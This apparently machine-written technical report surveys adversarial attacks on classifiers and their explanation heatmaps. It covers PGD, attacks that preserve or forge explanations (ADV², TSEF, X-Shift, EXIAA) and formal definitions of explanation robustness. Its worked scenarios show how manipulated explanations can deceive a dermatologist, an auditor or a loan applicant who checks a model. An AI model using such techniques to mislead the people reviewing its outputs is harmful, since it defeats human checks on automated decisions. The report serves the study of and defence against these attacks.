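# Adversarial robustness when the attacker targets both a model's prediction and its explanation

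## Classifiers, explanations and attacks

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most current image classifiers are deep neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's learned parameters why it chose a particular class for a particular photograph. Developers therefore often add an explanation method, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the prediction. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture. Research on adversarial robustness studies how such systems behave when an attacker deliberately alters their inputs. The attacker can target the prediction, the explanation, or both.

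Suppose a clinic uses a classifier to screen photographs of skin lesions. Before accepting a benign label, a dermatologist checks that the high scores in the explanation heatmap lie on the lesion and not on the surrounding skin. An attacker can add a faint pattern of pixel changes that makes the classifier label a malignant lesion benign, but such a pattern tends to disturb the heatmap too, and the dermatologist may notice. An attacker who knows about the check can look for a pattern that flips the label and leaves the heatmap looking normal. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) built attacks of this sort against four types of explanation method, with skin cancer diagnosis among their test applications. They reported that they could choose both the label and the heatmap.

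People check heatmaps because they sometimes expose faults that accuracy figures hide. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, describes one such case, in which a classifier recognised horses by a horse photographer's watermark. Almost all the work on attacks against explanations concerns the kind of scores a heatmap shows, for classifiers that mostly handle images. Some work in computer security deals with other inputs. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, examined networks that detect Android malware, malicious PDF files and vulnerabilities in source code, where the analyst reads scores for code tokens or file properties.

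### The XAI-system and its explanations

An explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) system consists of a classifier F and an explanation method h. Given an input x of d numbers, it returns a predicted class F(x) and an explanation h(x). A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each input feature a relevance score, commonly between 0 and 1. There are often fewer than d scores, since many methods score whole pixels instead of separate colour values, or blocks of pixels instead of single ones.

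This report concerns post-hoc explanation methods, which are applied to a trained model and compute the explanation with a function h, separately from the prediction F(x). In *SoK*, a survey of the field's attacks and defences, Noppel and Wressnegger point out that the two computations can therefore diverge and that an attacker can exploit the difference. Below, s(x) is the model's score for the class being explained, normally the predicted class.

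The simple gradient is among the oldest methods:

h(x) = |∂s(x)/∂x|

A pixel scores highly if a tiny change to it would move s(x) a lot. For a linear model s(x) = w·x, the gradient is w everywhere and describes the model completely. In a deep network, the gradient changes abruptly between neighbouring inputs, which is why these heatmaps look scattered. The standard version takes the gradient's absolute value, keeps the largest value across the three colour channels for each pixel, and usually rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Because the absolute value removes the sign, a viewer can't tell whether a bright pixel is evidence for or against the class.

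Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, for instance an all-black image, to x:

hᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

An example with one feature shows why Integrated Gradients uses an integral. Let s(x) = min(x, 1), with x = 2 and baseline x′ = 0. The gradient at x is zero, although the feature has raised the output from 0 to 1. Along the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so Integrated Gradients gives 2 × ½ = 1. In general, the scores add up to s(x) − s(x′).

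Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, whose early layers preserve the spatial layout of the image and produce a stack of small activation maps a₁, a₂, and so on. The method takes the maps from the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to its n cells, adds them, and enlarges the sum to the size of the input:

wₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ ∂s/∂aₖᵢ  and  h(x) = upscale(Σₖ wₖ aₖ)

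The result is a smooth, coarse heatmap that differs by class. In Noppel's example, a picture of a Labrador and a tabby cat, the heatmap for "Labrador" covers the dog and the heatmap for "tabby cat" covers the cat. Grad-CAM takes little computation because the gradients travel back through only the last few layers. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) chose it for the defence experiments in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* for that reason, and because earlier attacks had worked particularly well against it.

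LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no gradients and no access to the model's interior, only the ability to submit inputs and read class probabilities. It divides the image into segments, creates many variants in which random segments turn grey, and queries the model on each one. It then fits a linear model g that predicts the class probability from the list zᵢ of segments present in variant x̃ᵢ, by minimising

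Σᵢ π(x̃ᵢ) · (s(x̃ᵢ) − g(zᵢ))²

where the weight π depends on how far the variant lies from the original. The coefficients of g are the explanation. LIME makes about 2,000 queries by default. Noppel objects that images with grey patches resemble nothing in the training data, so the model's answers on them are unreliable.

SHAP follows the same procedure but uses a different weighting function, so that the regression yields Shapley values. In game theory, Shapley values divide a payout fairly among the players who produced it. SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the payout.

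Explanation methods can disagree even without an attacker. Warnecke and colleagues show a snippet of source code in which LIME gave two variables negative relevance, while layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score backwards through the network, gave them positive relevance. There may be no single correct heatmap to protect, and a robustness result applies to one model paired with one explanation method h.

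### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input x̃ that lies close to a natural input x and that the model classifies wrongly. Researchers usually define "close" by a norm ball, the set of all x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ δ. Under the L∞ norm, no single value may change by more than δ. Noppel's defence experiments use δ = 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. On a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, changes of that size can add up to a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, so a radius should be reported with its norm. The ball only approximates the set of changes a person would not notice.

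To find a point in the ball that fools the model, attackers commonly use projected gradient descent (PGD). They choose a loss L that is small when the attack succeeds, for example the cross-entropy between the model's output and the class they want. Starting from x, they repeat

x⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ⁱ⁾ − η · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ⁱ⁾)) )

The gradient gives the direction in which each pixel should move. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step η. The projection Π then moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. With η = 2/255 and δ = 8/255, a pixel that keeps moving in one direction reaches its limit after four steps.

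A prediction-only attack applies this procedure to the prediction and ignores the explanation. An explanation-aware attack has an objective that depends on h(x̃), alone or together with F(x̃). According to Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghorbani and colleagues proposed the first attack on explanations. Their method steps in the direction that changes h(x) most while keeping the predicted class the same and the perturbation small.

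PGD finds good attacks but does not certify that it has found the best one. If it fails on some input, a stronger search may still succeed there. The same weakness affects adversarial training, the most common defence, in which developers attack their own model during training. Write θ for the model's parameters, y for the correct label and v for the perturbation. Adversarial training looks for

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ δ of L(θ, x + v, y) ]

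where L is now the developer's loss, which is large when the model is wrong, and E denotes the average over the training data. Each round has two stages. With θ fixed, the developer approximates the inner maximum, typically with PGD steps that climb the loss. With the attacked inputs fixed and their correct labels attached, the developer then takes an ordinary training step on θ. Hahnemann and colleagues note that stronger or novel attacks often still fool models that went through this training, since the attack algorithm only approximates the worst case.

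The formula does not include h. A developer can add explanations to the formula by making the inner attack target them or by making the outer loss penalise changes to them.

### Distance between explanations

Determining whether an attack changed an explanation requires a measure of distance. Class labels are either equal or not, but two heatmaps can differ slightly in every pixel or greatly in a few, and the available measures give these differences different weights. Six measures are in common use, shown here for two explanations r and s, with similarities converted to distances.

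| Measure | Distance between r and s | Metric property that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean squared error | average of (rᵢ − sᵢ)² | triangle inequality |
| Cosine | 1 − r·s/(‖r‖‖s‖) | triangle inequality; r and 2r have distance 0 |
| Pearson correlation | the cosine distance after subtracting each explanation's mean | triangle inequality; r and 2r have distance 0 |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | 1 − SSIM, an index that compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch | triangle inequality |
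| Top-k overlap | 1 − the share of the k highest-scoring features that r and s have in common | different explanations can have distance 0 |
| Kendall rank correlation | share of feature pairs that r and s rank in opposite order (without ties) | different explanations can have distance 0 |

None of the six measures, in the form given, is a metric in the mathematical sense. Under a metric, every point has distance 0 to itself, different points have a positive distance, the distance is the same in both directions, and the direct distance between two points never exceeds the distance by way of a third (the triangle inequality).

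Mean squared error violates the triangle inequality because it squares differences. For three one-pixel explanations with the values 0, 0.5 and 1, the two short distances are 0.25 each, but the long one is 1, which is more than their sum. Taking the square root fixes this, because the result is Euclidean distance up to a constant factor. Cosine distance also violates the triangle inequality. The explanations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at distance 1 from each other, but each is only about 0.29 from (1, 1). Rescaling every explanation to run from 0 to 1 fixes the problem that cosine distance is zero between r and 2r, but it does not fix the violation of the triangle inequality.

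Defenders of the two rank-based measures argue that only the order of the features matters to a reader. But a small change in the scores usually leaves the ranking unchanged, so the gradient of the distance is zero almost everywhere. An attacker or developer who uses gradients therefore has to optimise a smooth substitute.

The failures matter because Noppel and Wressnegger state their definitions of robustness for metric spaces, and some of their proofs about how the definitions relate use the triangle inequality. If two explanations both lie within ε of a third, they lie within 2ε of each other under a true metric, but only within 4ε under mean squared error. A theorem about metrics therefore does not automatically apply to an experiment that reports mean squared error. Noppel and Wressnegger also warn that top-k overlap and Kendall correlation might lack the properties their framework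 requires.

### What the attacker knows and may change

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and can alter. Zhang and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who has complete access to the classifier and the explanation method, including their architectures and parameters. They call this assumption conservative and realistic. A black-box attacker, who has only query access, can train a substitute classifier on the responses and derive a substitute explanation method from it. The terms white-box and black-box also describe explanation methods, regardless of the attacker's access. For example, LIME is a black-box method even when the attacker can see every weight of the model.

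The substitution argument assumes that the attacker knows which explanation method to imitate. Hahnemann and colleagues count at least 150 methods and note that a defender could use several, or pick one at random, so the attacker would have to guess. Baniecki and Biecek describe a test in which an attack forged one method's heatmap, while the average over several methods was more robust. But that attack targeted only a single method, and an attacker who knows about the averaging can target the average.

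In the standard threat model, the attacker alters one input after training and must stay within the norm ball. Narrower threat models may restrict the attacker to a small region of the image, let the attacker increase values but not lower them, or require the same change to every input. Noppel gives the example of someone who tampers with a sensor in the supply chain so that it later adds a pattern to its recordings, including ones the attacker never sees.

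Other attackers alter the model's weights or poison its training data, sometimes to install a backdoor that activates only when a trigger pattern appears in the input. Attacks on inputs leave the model and the explanation method unchanged.

An attacker can also exploit explanations without wanting to influence them. Suppose a service returns the raw gradient of the class score with every answer. A customer who cannot see the weights then gets information that PGD would otherwise have to compute from them, and can use it to fool the classifier. If the service returns absolute values, the customer still learns which pixels matter, but not in which direction to push them. This is still a prediction-only attack, because the attacker does not care what heatmap the altered input produces. The service can hinder it by releasing coarser explanations or none. In the clinic, the attacker does care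 about the heatmap, because the dermatologist will look at it. Withholding it would not help her, since she needs it for the check.

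## What the attacker can aim for, and how attacked inputs are computed

The attacker in the clinic wants a wrong label and a normal-looking heatmap. A competitor who wants to discredit the same classifier might leave every label correct and make the heatmaps highlight bare skin, until the dermatologists stop trusting the product. Noppel and Wressnegger classify such goals by whether the attacker alters, preserves or ignores each of the two outputs.

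### Four goals and one objective

| Attack | Prediction | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction-only | alter | ignore |
| Explanation-preserving | alter | preserve |
| Prediction-preserving | preserve | alter |
| Dual | alter | alter |

Noppel and Wressnegger do not count preserving both the prediction and the explanation as an attack, because it achieves nothing. Their scheme has no category for an attacker who wants a different explanation and does not care about the label. On any single input, such an attack is prediction-preserving if the label stays the same and dual if it changes.

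All four goals fit the same optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the x̃ that minimises

L_F(x̃) + λ · L_h(x̃)  subject to  ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ δ

The prediction loss L_F and the explanation loss L_h are small when the model's prediction and explanation, respectively, are what the attacker wants. The weight λ sets how much L_h counts, and λ = 0 gives the prediction-only attack. Noppel and Wressnegger add the two losses without a weight. In practice, an attacker has to choose a weight because a cross-entropy and a distance between heatmaps have different scales.

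To alter the prediction, the attacker can use the same L_F as in a prediction-only attack, such as the cross-entropy with the desired wrong class. To preserve it, they use the cross-entropy with the original class. To preserve the explanation, they set L_h to the distance d(h(x̃), h(x)). An attacker who wants to alter the explanation has three options:

- **Untargeted.** Any explanation far from the original will do. L_h = 1/d(h(x̃), h(x)), which shrinks as the distance grows.
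- **Targeted.** The attacker wants one particular explanation t, whatever the input. L_h = d(h(x̃), t).
- **Semi-targeted.** The attacker derives the target from each input's own explanation by a rule μ, such as swapping high and low scores. L_h = d(h(x̃), μ(h(x), x)).

Semi-targeted and targeted attacks differ only when the attacker handles multiple inputs, because μ yields just one target for a single input. Noppel and Wressnegger describe an attacker who may change only a small patch of each image. The patch strongly influences the prediction, so an accurate heatmap would highlight it and expose the attack. The attacker therefore penalises relevance inside the patch and tries to leave the rest of the heatmap intact.

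The explanation method cannot produce some targets, possibly including a heatmap with zero relevance everywhere. Attackers can instead use the heatmap of another natural image as t. The method can certainly produce that heatmap, though perhaps not for any input within distance δ of x.

### The goals on a function of two features

Take a classifier of two numbers with the margin

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + sin(100·x₂)/100

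It predicts one class when g is positive and the other when g is negative. The explanation is the gradient of g, whichever class the classifier predicts:

h(x) = (1, cos(100·x₂))

The sine term changes g by at most 0.01, so x₁ decides the class almost everywhere. But the sine term's slope ranges from −1 to 1, so the explanation can give x₂ as much relevance as x₁.

| Attack | Move | Margin g | Explanation h |
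| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction-preserving | (0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0.0314) | 0.5 to 0.5 | (1, 1) to (1, −1) |
| Explanation-preserving | (0.01, 0) to (−0.01, 0) | 0.01 to −0.01 | (1, 1) to (1, 1) |
| Dual | (0.01, 0) to (−0.01, 0.0314) | 0.01 to −0.01 | (1, 1) to (1, −1) |

The prediction-preserving attacker moves x₂ by about π/100, half a cycle of the wave. This changes the margin by less than 0.0001 but changes the relevance of x₂ from 1 to −1. The explanation-preserving attacker crosses the class boundary by changing only x₁, which has no effect on h. The dual attacker makes both changes at once.

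The same function shows the three ways to alter an explanation. An untargeted attacker at (0.5, 0) does best by producing (1, −1), the possible explanation farthest from (1, 1). A targeted attacker who wants x₂ to look irrelevant can reach (1, 0) by moving x₂ a quarter of a cycle, about 0.0157. The target (0, 1) is impossible because the first score is always 1. A semi-targeted attacker who wants to reverse the sign of the second score can do so on every input by adding 0.0314 to x₂. If the explanation showed absolute values, as the usual simple gradient does, reversing the sign would not change it, and the largest visible change would be from (1, 1) to (1, 0).

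In these examples the attacker can pursue one goal without compromising the other, but this is no longer true when δ is small. For example, if the input starts at (0.02, 0) and each feature can change by at most 0.015, lowering x₁ to 0.005 does not make g negative. The attacker must also lower x₂ below about −0.0052, where the explanation's second score has dropped from 1 to 0.87. An explanation-aware attacker stops just past the boundary and keeps the explanation close to (1, 0.87). A prediction-only attacker who runs PGD continues to the limit at (0.005, −0.015), where the explanation is (1, 0.07).

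The choice of λ can also determine whether the attack works. Suppose the attacker in this example uses L_F = max(0, g) and Euclidean distance for L_h. For any λ above about 0.017, the weighted sum reaches its minimum at a point where g is still positive. The weight on preserving the explanation is then too large for the class to flip.

### Differentiating an explanation

To minimise the weighted sum by gradient descent, the attacker has to know how h(x̃) changes with the input. If h is itself a gradient, this requires second derivatives of the network. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z). Such a network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders. The second derivative is therefore zero wherever it exists, and it doesn't show the attacker which way to move the input to change h(x̃).

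Attackers get round this by replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve called softplus:

softplus_β(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

Softplus approaches the ReLU as β grows, but its second derivative is nonzero everywhere. The attacker optimises x̃ on a copy of the network that uses softplus, then checks the result on the original network.

A gradient attack can also stall on a smooth function. In the example above, the derivative of cos(100·x₂) is zero at x₂ = 0, so a gradient attack on the explanation stays at (0.5, 0) if it starts exactly there. A small random first step avoids this.

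### The first attacks on image explanations

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, designed a prediction-preserving attack whose loss does not include the predicted class. The attack takes 300 steps that push the explanation away from the original, then returns the input whose explanation changed most among those for which the predicted label is unchanged.

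They tried three ways of measuring that change. The top-k attack lowers the total relevance of the k features that originally scored highest, which is a smooth substitute for top-k overlap. The mass-centre attack shifts the heatmap's centre of gravity as far as it can. In what they call the targeted attack, the attacker picks a region of the image and concentrates relevance there. This is a looser goal than matching a target explanation t, since many heatmaps would satisfy it.

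In their main test, Ghorbani and colleagues used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, had labelled correctly. They attacked the simple gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which scores features by how far they move the network's activations from those of a reference input. For comparison, they also randomly raised or lowered each pixel by δ brightness steps. They concluded that small systematic perturbations could dramatically change all three kinds of explanation without changing the label. In their examples with δ = 8, the mass-centre attack moved the relevance to features that a person would not consider important.

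Influence functions, which explain a prediction by the training examples that affected it most, have the same weakness as heatmaps. Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked these, using a network trained to tell roses from sunflowers. They perturbed a test image to reduce the influence of the three training images that had most affected its prediction.

An untargeted attack can leave a heatmap that looks broken, which may itself warn the user. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new heatmap. They minimised

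‖h(x̃) − t‖² + γ‖f(x̃) − f(x)‖²

where f(x) is the network's full vector of outputs, one for each class, and γ weights the prediction term. Keeping all of f(x) is stricter than keeping the label, because a user who also watches the model's confidence would see almost no difference.

Dombrowski and colleagues ran the attack on 100 randomly selected images for each of six explanation methods. They picked two ImageNet photographs at a time, used the explanation of one as the target t, and perturbed the other for a few thousand steps against VGG-16, a standard image classifier. Every image kept its predicted class, and the median change in the output vector was around 10⁻³ for every method. The new explanations closely resembled their targets by structural similarity, Pearson correlation and mean squared error. Results were comparable on three other network architectures and a second dataset.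 In one demonstration, the heatmap spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the effect to the strong curvature of the network's output surface.

Their loss contains no limit δ. They kept pixel values in the valid range and measured afterwards how similar the two images were. The experiment is good evidence that such images exist close to the originals, but it gives no success rate for a fixed radius.

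Zhang and colleagues added misclassification to the attacker's goals. Their method, ADV², optimises a prediction loss and an explanation loss together. Noppel and Wressnegger list it under both explanation-preserving and dual attacks because the attacker can choose either the original heatmap or a different one as the target explanation.

### Attacks on time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), and an explanation marks the stretches that mattered for the prediction. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed an attack for such data, called TSEF, in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*. For every correctly classified series, they chose a wrong class at random. The attacker had to make the classifier predict that class while also making the explanation match a reference.

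In this report's terms, this is mostly an explanation-preserving attack, despite the paper's title. Wang and colleagues used annotations of the truly relevant stretches as the reference where a dataset had them, and the top 10% of features in the original explanation where it didn't. They assumed a white-box attacker who may change each value by up to 10% of the series' range, well above the 8/255 (about 3%) that is common for images.

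The table gives results for TimeX++, an explanation method for time series. The first number in each cell is the share of inputs that the model assigned to the wrong class the attacker chose. The second is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if the explanation ranks every feature in the reference above every feature outside it.

| Attack | LowVar | SeqComb-MV | ECG | PAM | Epilepsy |
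| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 0.014 / 0.786 | 0.090 / 0.452 | 0.093 / 0.636 | – | – |
| PGD, prediction-only | 0.846 / 0.258 | 0.745 / 0.484 | 0.946 / 0.639 | 0.597 / 0.696 | 0.191 / 0.658 |
| ADV², adapted | 0.795 / 0.617 | 0.735 / 0.630 | 0.935 / 0.705 | 0.585 / 0.820 | 0.190 / 0.837 |
| TSEF | 0.848 / 0.845 | 0.789 / 0.661 | 0.951 / 0.713 | 0.614 / 0.876 | 0.199 / 0.912 |

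The clearest case is LowVar, a synthetic dataset. PGD moved 85% of inputs to the wrong class but badly degraded their explanations. TSEF succeeded equally often, and the explanations for its attacked inputs matched the annotations better than those for inputs with harmless random noise. An auditor who accepts a prediction because its explanation looks right would have accepted TSEF's wrong predictions.

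On ECG, agreement with the annotations was 0.639 under PGD and 0.636 under random noise. By this measure, a prediction-only attacker who made no effort to protect the explanation damaged it no more than noise did. Wang and colleagues write that the explanations typically drift a lot under such attacks. That holds for LowVar, but on ECG and SeqComb-MV an auditor with the annotations would have had little to notice.

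TSEF performed poorly on the Epilepsy dataset. It preserved the explanations almost perfectly, but this means little because TSEF, like the other two attacks, made the model predict the wrong class on only a fifth of the inputs.

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why prediction-only attacks can spoil explanations of long series. Let the reference region contain m of the d values in the input. They consider a single step that moves every value by δ in the direction that favours the wrong class. Under technical conditions on the network and on δ, the expected relevance outside the region is then at least

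c · δ · (d − m)

for a constant c > 0 that does not depend on d. Each outside value picks up only a little relevance, but the total grows with the length of the series. TSEF avoids this by editing a few connected stretches and changing them through their frequency content, so that the edits follow the rhythm of the signal. When Wang and colleagues removed the restriction to a few stretches, success on SeqComb-MV fell from 0.789 to 0.491.

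### CLIP explanation maps

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) attacks CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP converts the image and each candidate label into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and picks the label whose embedding is most similar to the image's. A heatmap of each image patch's similarity to a label, measured in the same way, can serve as an explanation. Computing this heatmap doesn't involve gradients, so the attacker needs only first derivatives.

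X-Shift is a prediction-preserving attack. Its explanation loss raises the similarity between some patches and an unrelated word, such as "ground", and lowers it for the rest. A cross-entropy term keeps the original label as the prediction. Other terms make the unrelated word score higher than the other labels patch by patch and keep the heatmap from becoming diffuse.

To measure the shift, Babadi and Karimipour compared the top-scoring patches before and after the attack. They divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in either set, so 1 means no change. Across three versions of CLIP, the result was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet and, on two photo collections, 0.56 to 0.61 for MS-COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 for Flickr30k. The heatmaps moved noticeably on ImageNet, where as few as about 62% of the top patches stayed the same, but hardly at all in some Flickr30k runs, where up to about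 93% did.

They report that no class probability changed by more than 0.004 in the main experiment, but a small change in probability does not prove that the predicted label stayed the same. In their own comparison, prediction-only attacks flipped the class without changing any probability by more than 0.0061. X-Shift's two test cases in that comparison are better evidence, because the label did stay the same with δ = 4/255.

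Babadi and Karimipour also tested X-Shift with parts of the loss removed. The overlap of top patches was 0.72 without the main explanation loss and 0.79 with the full loss. Lower overlap means a larger shift, so these figures contradict their conclusion that the main explanation loss drives the shift. The version without that loss still included the patch-by-patch term, which also acts on the heatmap and may explain the result. They describe X-Shift as a grey-box attack, but it uses gradients through the network, so the attacker needs the weights or something equivalent.

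### An attack that needs only queries

*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that uses no gradients. The attacker sees only the predictions and explanations that the system returns. The attacker finds the class the model ranks second for the original image and takes a picture that the model assigns to that class with high confidence. The attacker then requests the explanation of this second picture and blends the values of its most relevant pixels faintly into the original. The attack takes one step and requires no optimisation. It is prediction-preserving, and it is untargeted because the attacker cannot choose the resulting heatmap.

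Pesce and colleagues measured how much an explanation changed by summing the absolute changes and dividing by the original explanation's total. On this scale, two explanations with equal totals and no overlap differ by 200%. They compared their attack with random Gaussian noise on ImageNet images. For a vision transformer explained by DeepLIFT SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, they blended in 10% of the positively scored features at a weight of 3%. This changed the explanation by 72%, while noise changed it by 32%. The model's confidence in the original class moved by about one percentage point.

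The attack's advantage over noise nearly disappeared on ResNet-18, a convolutional network. With the same explanation method and settings, the attack changed explanations by 38% and noise changed them by 35%. With only 1% of the features, noise changed them more, by 15% against 12%. The comparison also slightly favours the attack, because its images differ more from the originals than the noisy ones do, as measured by structural similarity. Much of the effect on ResNet-18 therefore occurs because the explanations are fragile under any disturbance. A user who treats a changed heatmap as a sign of attack would get many false alarms from ordinary noise.

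### When a person can still be deceived

The numerical distances in these studies do not measure whether the output would fool a person. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, ask when an attack can succeed against a person who sees the input, the prediction and the explanation together. They argue from cases and do not measure how people react.

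When an attack changes only the prediction, a person who sees the input can tell at once that the model is wrong, because the perturbation is invisible and a dog labelled "cat" still looks like a dog. The attack works anyway if nobody can step in quickly enough, as with a self-driving car, or if nobody looks at individual decisions, as in mass content filtering. In those cases, the attacker can ignore the explanation.

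Preserving the explanation does not always help the attacker. In the earlier picture of a Labrador and a tabby cat, if an attacker changes the label from "Labrador" to "tabby cat" but keeps the heatmap, the heatmap still covers the dog, which contradicts the new label. A dual attacker who also moves the heatmap onto the cat makes the explanation match the label, and even a careful viewer may accept the result because the picture does contain a cat. A heatmap that fits neither the true class nor the predicted one is the worst choice for a dual attacker, and Vadillo and colleagues consider this kind of attack the hardest to carry out unnoticed.

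In the clinic, an attacker who changes a correct "malignant" to a false "benign" can keep the original heatmap, because it highlights the lesion and so fits either label. Vadillo and colleagues call such an explanation ambiguous. Feature attributions are prone to this ambiguity because they show which pixels mattered but not how the model used them.

Which attacks can work depends on the person's expertise. Someone with no expertise cannot check the label or the explanation, so any of the attacks may fool them. A person with moderate expertise may be unable to diagnose a skin lesion but know that the darker spots matter, so the explanation has to fit the visible features or the predicted label. An expert will normally recognise a wrong label, so the attacker is limited to ambiguous inputs and ambiguous explanations.

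An attacker can also exploit an expert's mistakes, in what Vadillo and colleagues call a human error confirmation attack. Suppose a doctor has reached the wrong diagnosis and the classifier has the right one. The attacker changes the classifier's output to match the doctor's diagnosis, which removes the disagreement that might have prompted the doctor to reconsider. The doctor's knowledge doesn't protect against this attack, because the doctor already believes the false label.

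A prediction-preserving attack produces no wrong label that could reveal it. Vadillo and colleagues describe a bank's model that correctly rejects a loan application but gives a false reason, so the applicant works on the wrong problem and is rejected again. The attacker could also make the explanation point to race or religion, so that the bank appears to discriminate. The applicant can check the decision against their own finances but has no second explanation to check the first against.

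## How robustness is defined when the explanation counts

A prediction is robust around an input x if every input within distance δ of x gets the same class as x. A definition for explanations needs a limit on acceptable change, because a heatmap can change slightly without misleading anyone. It must also allow for changes that are correct, for instance when the model predicts another class. Researchers have handled these points differently, and some have given different definitions the same name.

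### Two early definitions

Warnecke and colleagues include robustness among six criteria for choosing an explanation method in computer security. They call a method robust if no adversarial perturbation can decouple its relevance scores from the prediction. They give no formula for "decouple", and they judge each method's robustness from published attacks instead of running their own.

Under their wording, the explanation must describe what the model does, a condition that later definitions drop. The earlier two-feature classifier has margin g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + sin(100·x₂)/100 and explanation h(x) = (1, cos(100·x₂)). The prediction-preserving attack changed its explanation from (1, 1) to (1, −1), which is still the correct gradient, so the explanation is arguably still coupled to the model. Conversely, if a method returns the same heatmap for every input, no attacker can change that heatmap,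 but it explains nothing.

Warnecke and colleagues test whether an explanation matches the model by deleting the k highest-scoring features and recording how far the class score falls, since a good explanation should pick out features the model needs. Running this test on attacked inputs would be one way to make "decouple" measurable, but their definition of robustness does not include it.

They also treat stability as a separate criterion, which a method meets if repeated runs on the same input give nearly the same top k features. The output of sampling methods such as LIME and SHAP can vary from run to run. LEMNA, a sampling method designed for security applications, gave some features of a PDF file high relevance in one run and very little in the next. A formal definition that treats h as a fixed function applies to such methods only if the random seed is fixed. Otherwise the system can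 fail the definition even without an attacker.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) used a number instead of a verbal condition. According to Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, they estimated robustness by the local Lipschitz constant of the explanation. In general, the local Lipschitz constant of h around x is the largest value of

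‖h(x̃) − h(x)‖ / ‖x̃ − x‖  over all x̃ ≠ x with ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ δ

If the largest ratio of explanation change to input change is 5, the explanation never moves more than five times as far as the input. Finding this ratio requires searching for the most disruptive perturbation, so the measurement is itself an attack, and Noppel and Wressnegger list it as one. As with any attack, a search that misses the worst perturbation makes the system look more robust than it is.

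### Restrictions and constraints

Noppel and Wressnegger put definitions of this kind into a common form, written R|C. The restriction R determines which pairs of inputs the definition covers, and the constraint C limits how their explanations may differ. An XAI-system is R|C-robust around x if

for every x̃: R(x, x̃) implies C(x, x̃)

If a pair does not satisfy R, its explanations may differ in any way. The scheme has two restrictions and three constraints. A definition can use either restriction, both or neither. In the formulas, d is a distance between two inputs or between two explanations, and these two distances can be of different kinds.

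| Part | Short name | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restriction: same class | ClsEq | F(x) = F(x̃) |
| Restriction: nearby inputs | Loc | d(x, x̃) ≤ δ |
| Constraint: Lipschitz continuity | Lip | d(h(x), γ·h(x̃)) ≤ K·d(x, x̃) for some γ > 0 |
| Constraint: similar explanations | ExplSim | d(h(x), γ·h(x̃)) ≤ ε for some γ > 0 |
| Constraint: equal explanations | ExplEq | h(x) = γ·h(x̃) for some γ > 0 |

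The factor γ allows for explanations that differ only in overall scale. It also causes a problem, discussed below. Until then, γ = 1.

Loc reflects the threat model, in which the attacker may change the input only slightly. It also excludes pairs of unrelated photographs, whose heatmaps should differ.

Definitions include ClsEq because an explanation is specific to a class. If a model labels one picture a dog and a nearby one a cat, the first explanation is about why the picture was labeled a dog and the second about why it was labeled a cat, so Noppel and Wressnegger argue that a definition has to allow them to differ more. Suppose the system explains the score of the predicted class, as is usual, and that in the two-feature classifier this score is g for one class and −g for the other. At the boundary, the explanation then jumps from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), a distance of about 2.8, however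 close the two inputs are. ClsEq excludes such pairs, but it also excludes every pair in which an attacker changes the class, so a definition with ClsEq does not cover dual attacks.

An unrestricted definition is reasonable only with Lip, whose limit grows with the distance between the inputs. Unrestricted ExplSim would force all explanations to be nearly alike, and unrestricted ExplEq would force them to be identical. Noppel and Wressnegger set both aside as too strict to be relevant. They also set aside ClsEq|ExplEq, which as a general requirement allows only one explanation per class. Combining the four restriction options (none, ClsEq, Loc, and Loc+ClsEq) with the three constraints gives twelve definitions, of which nine remain.

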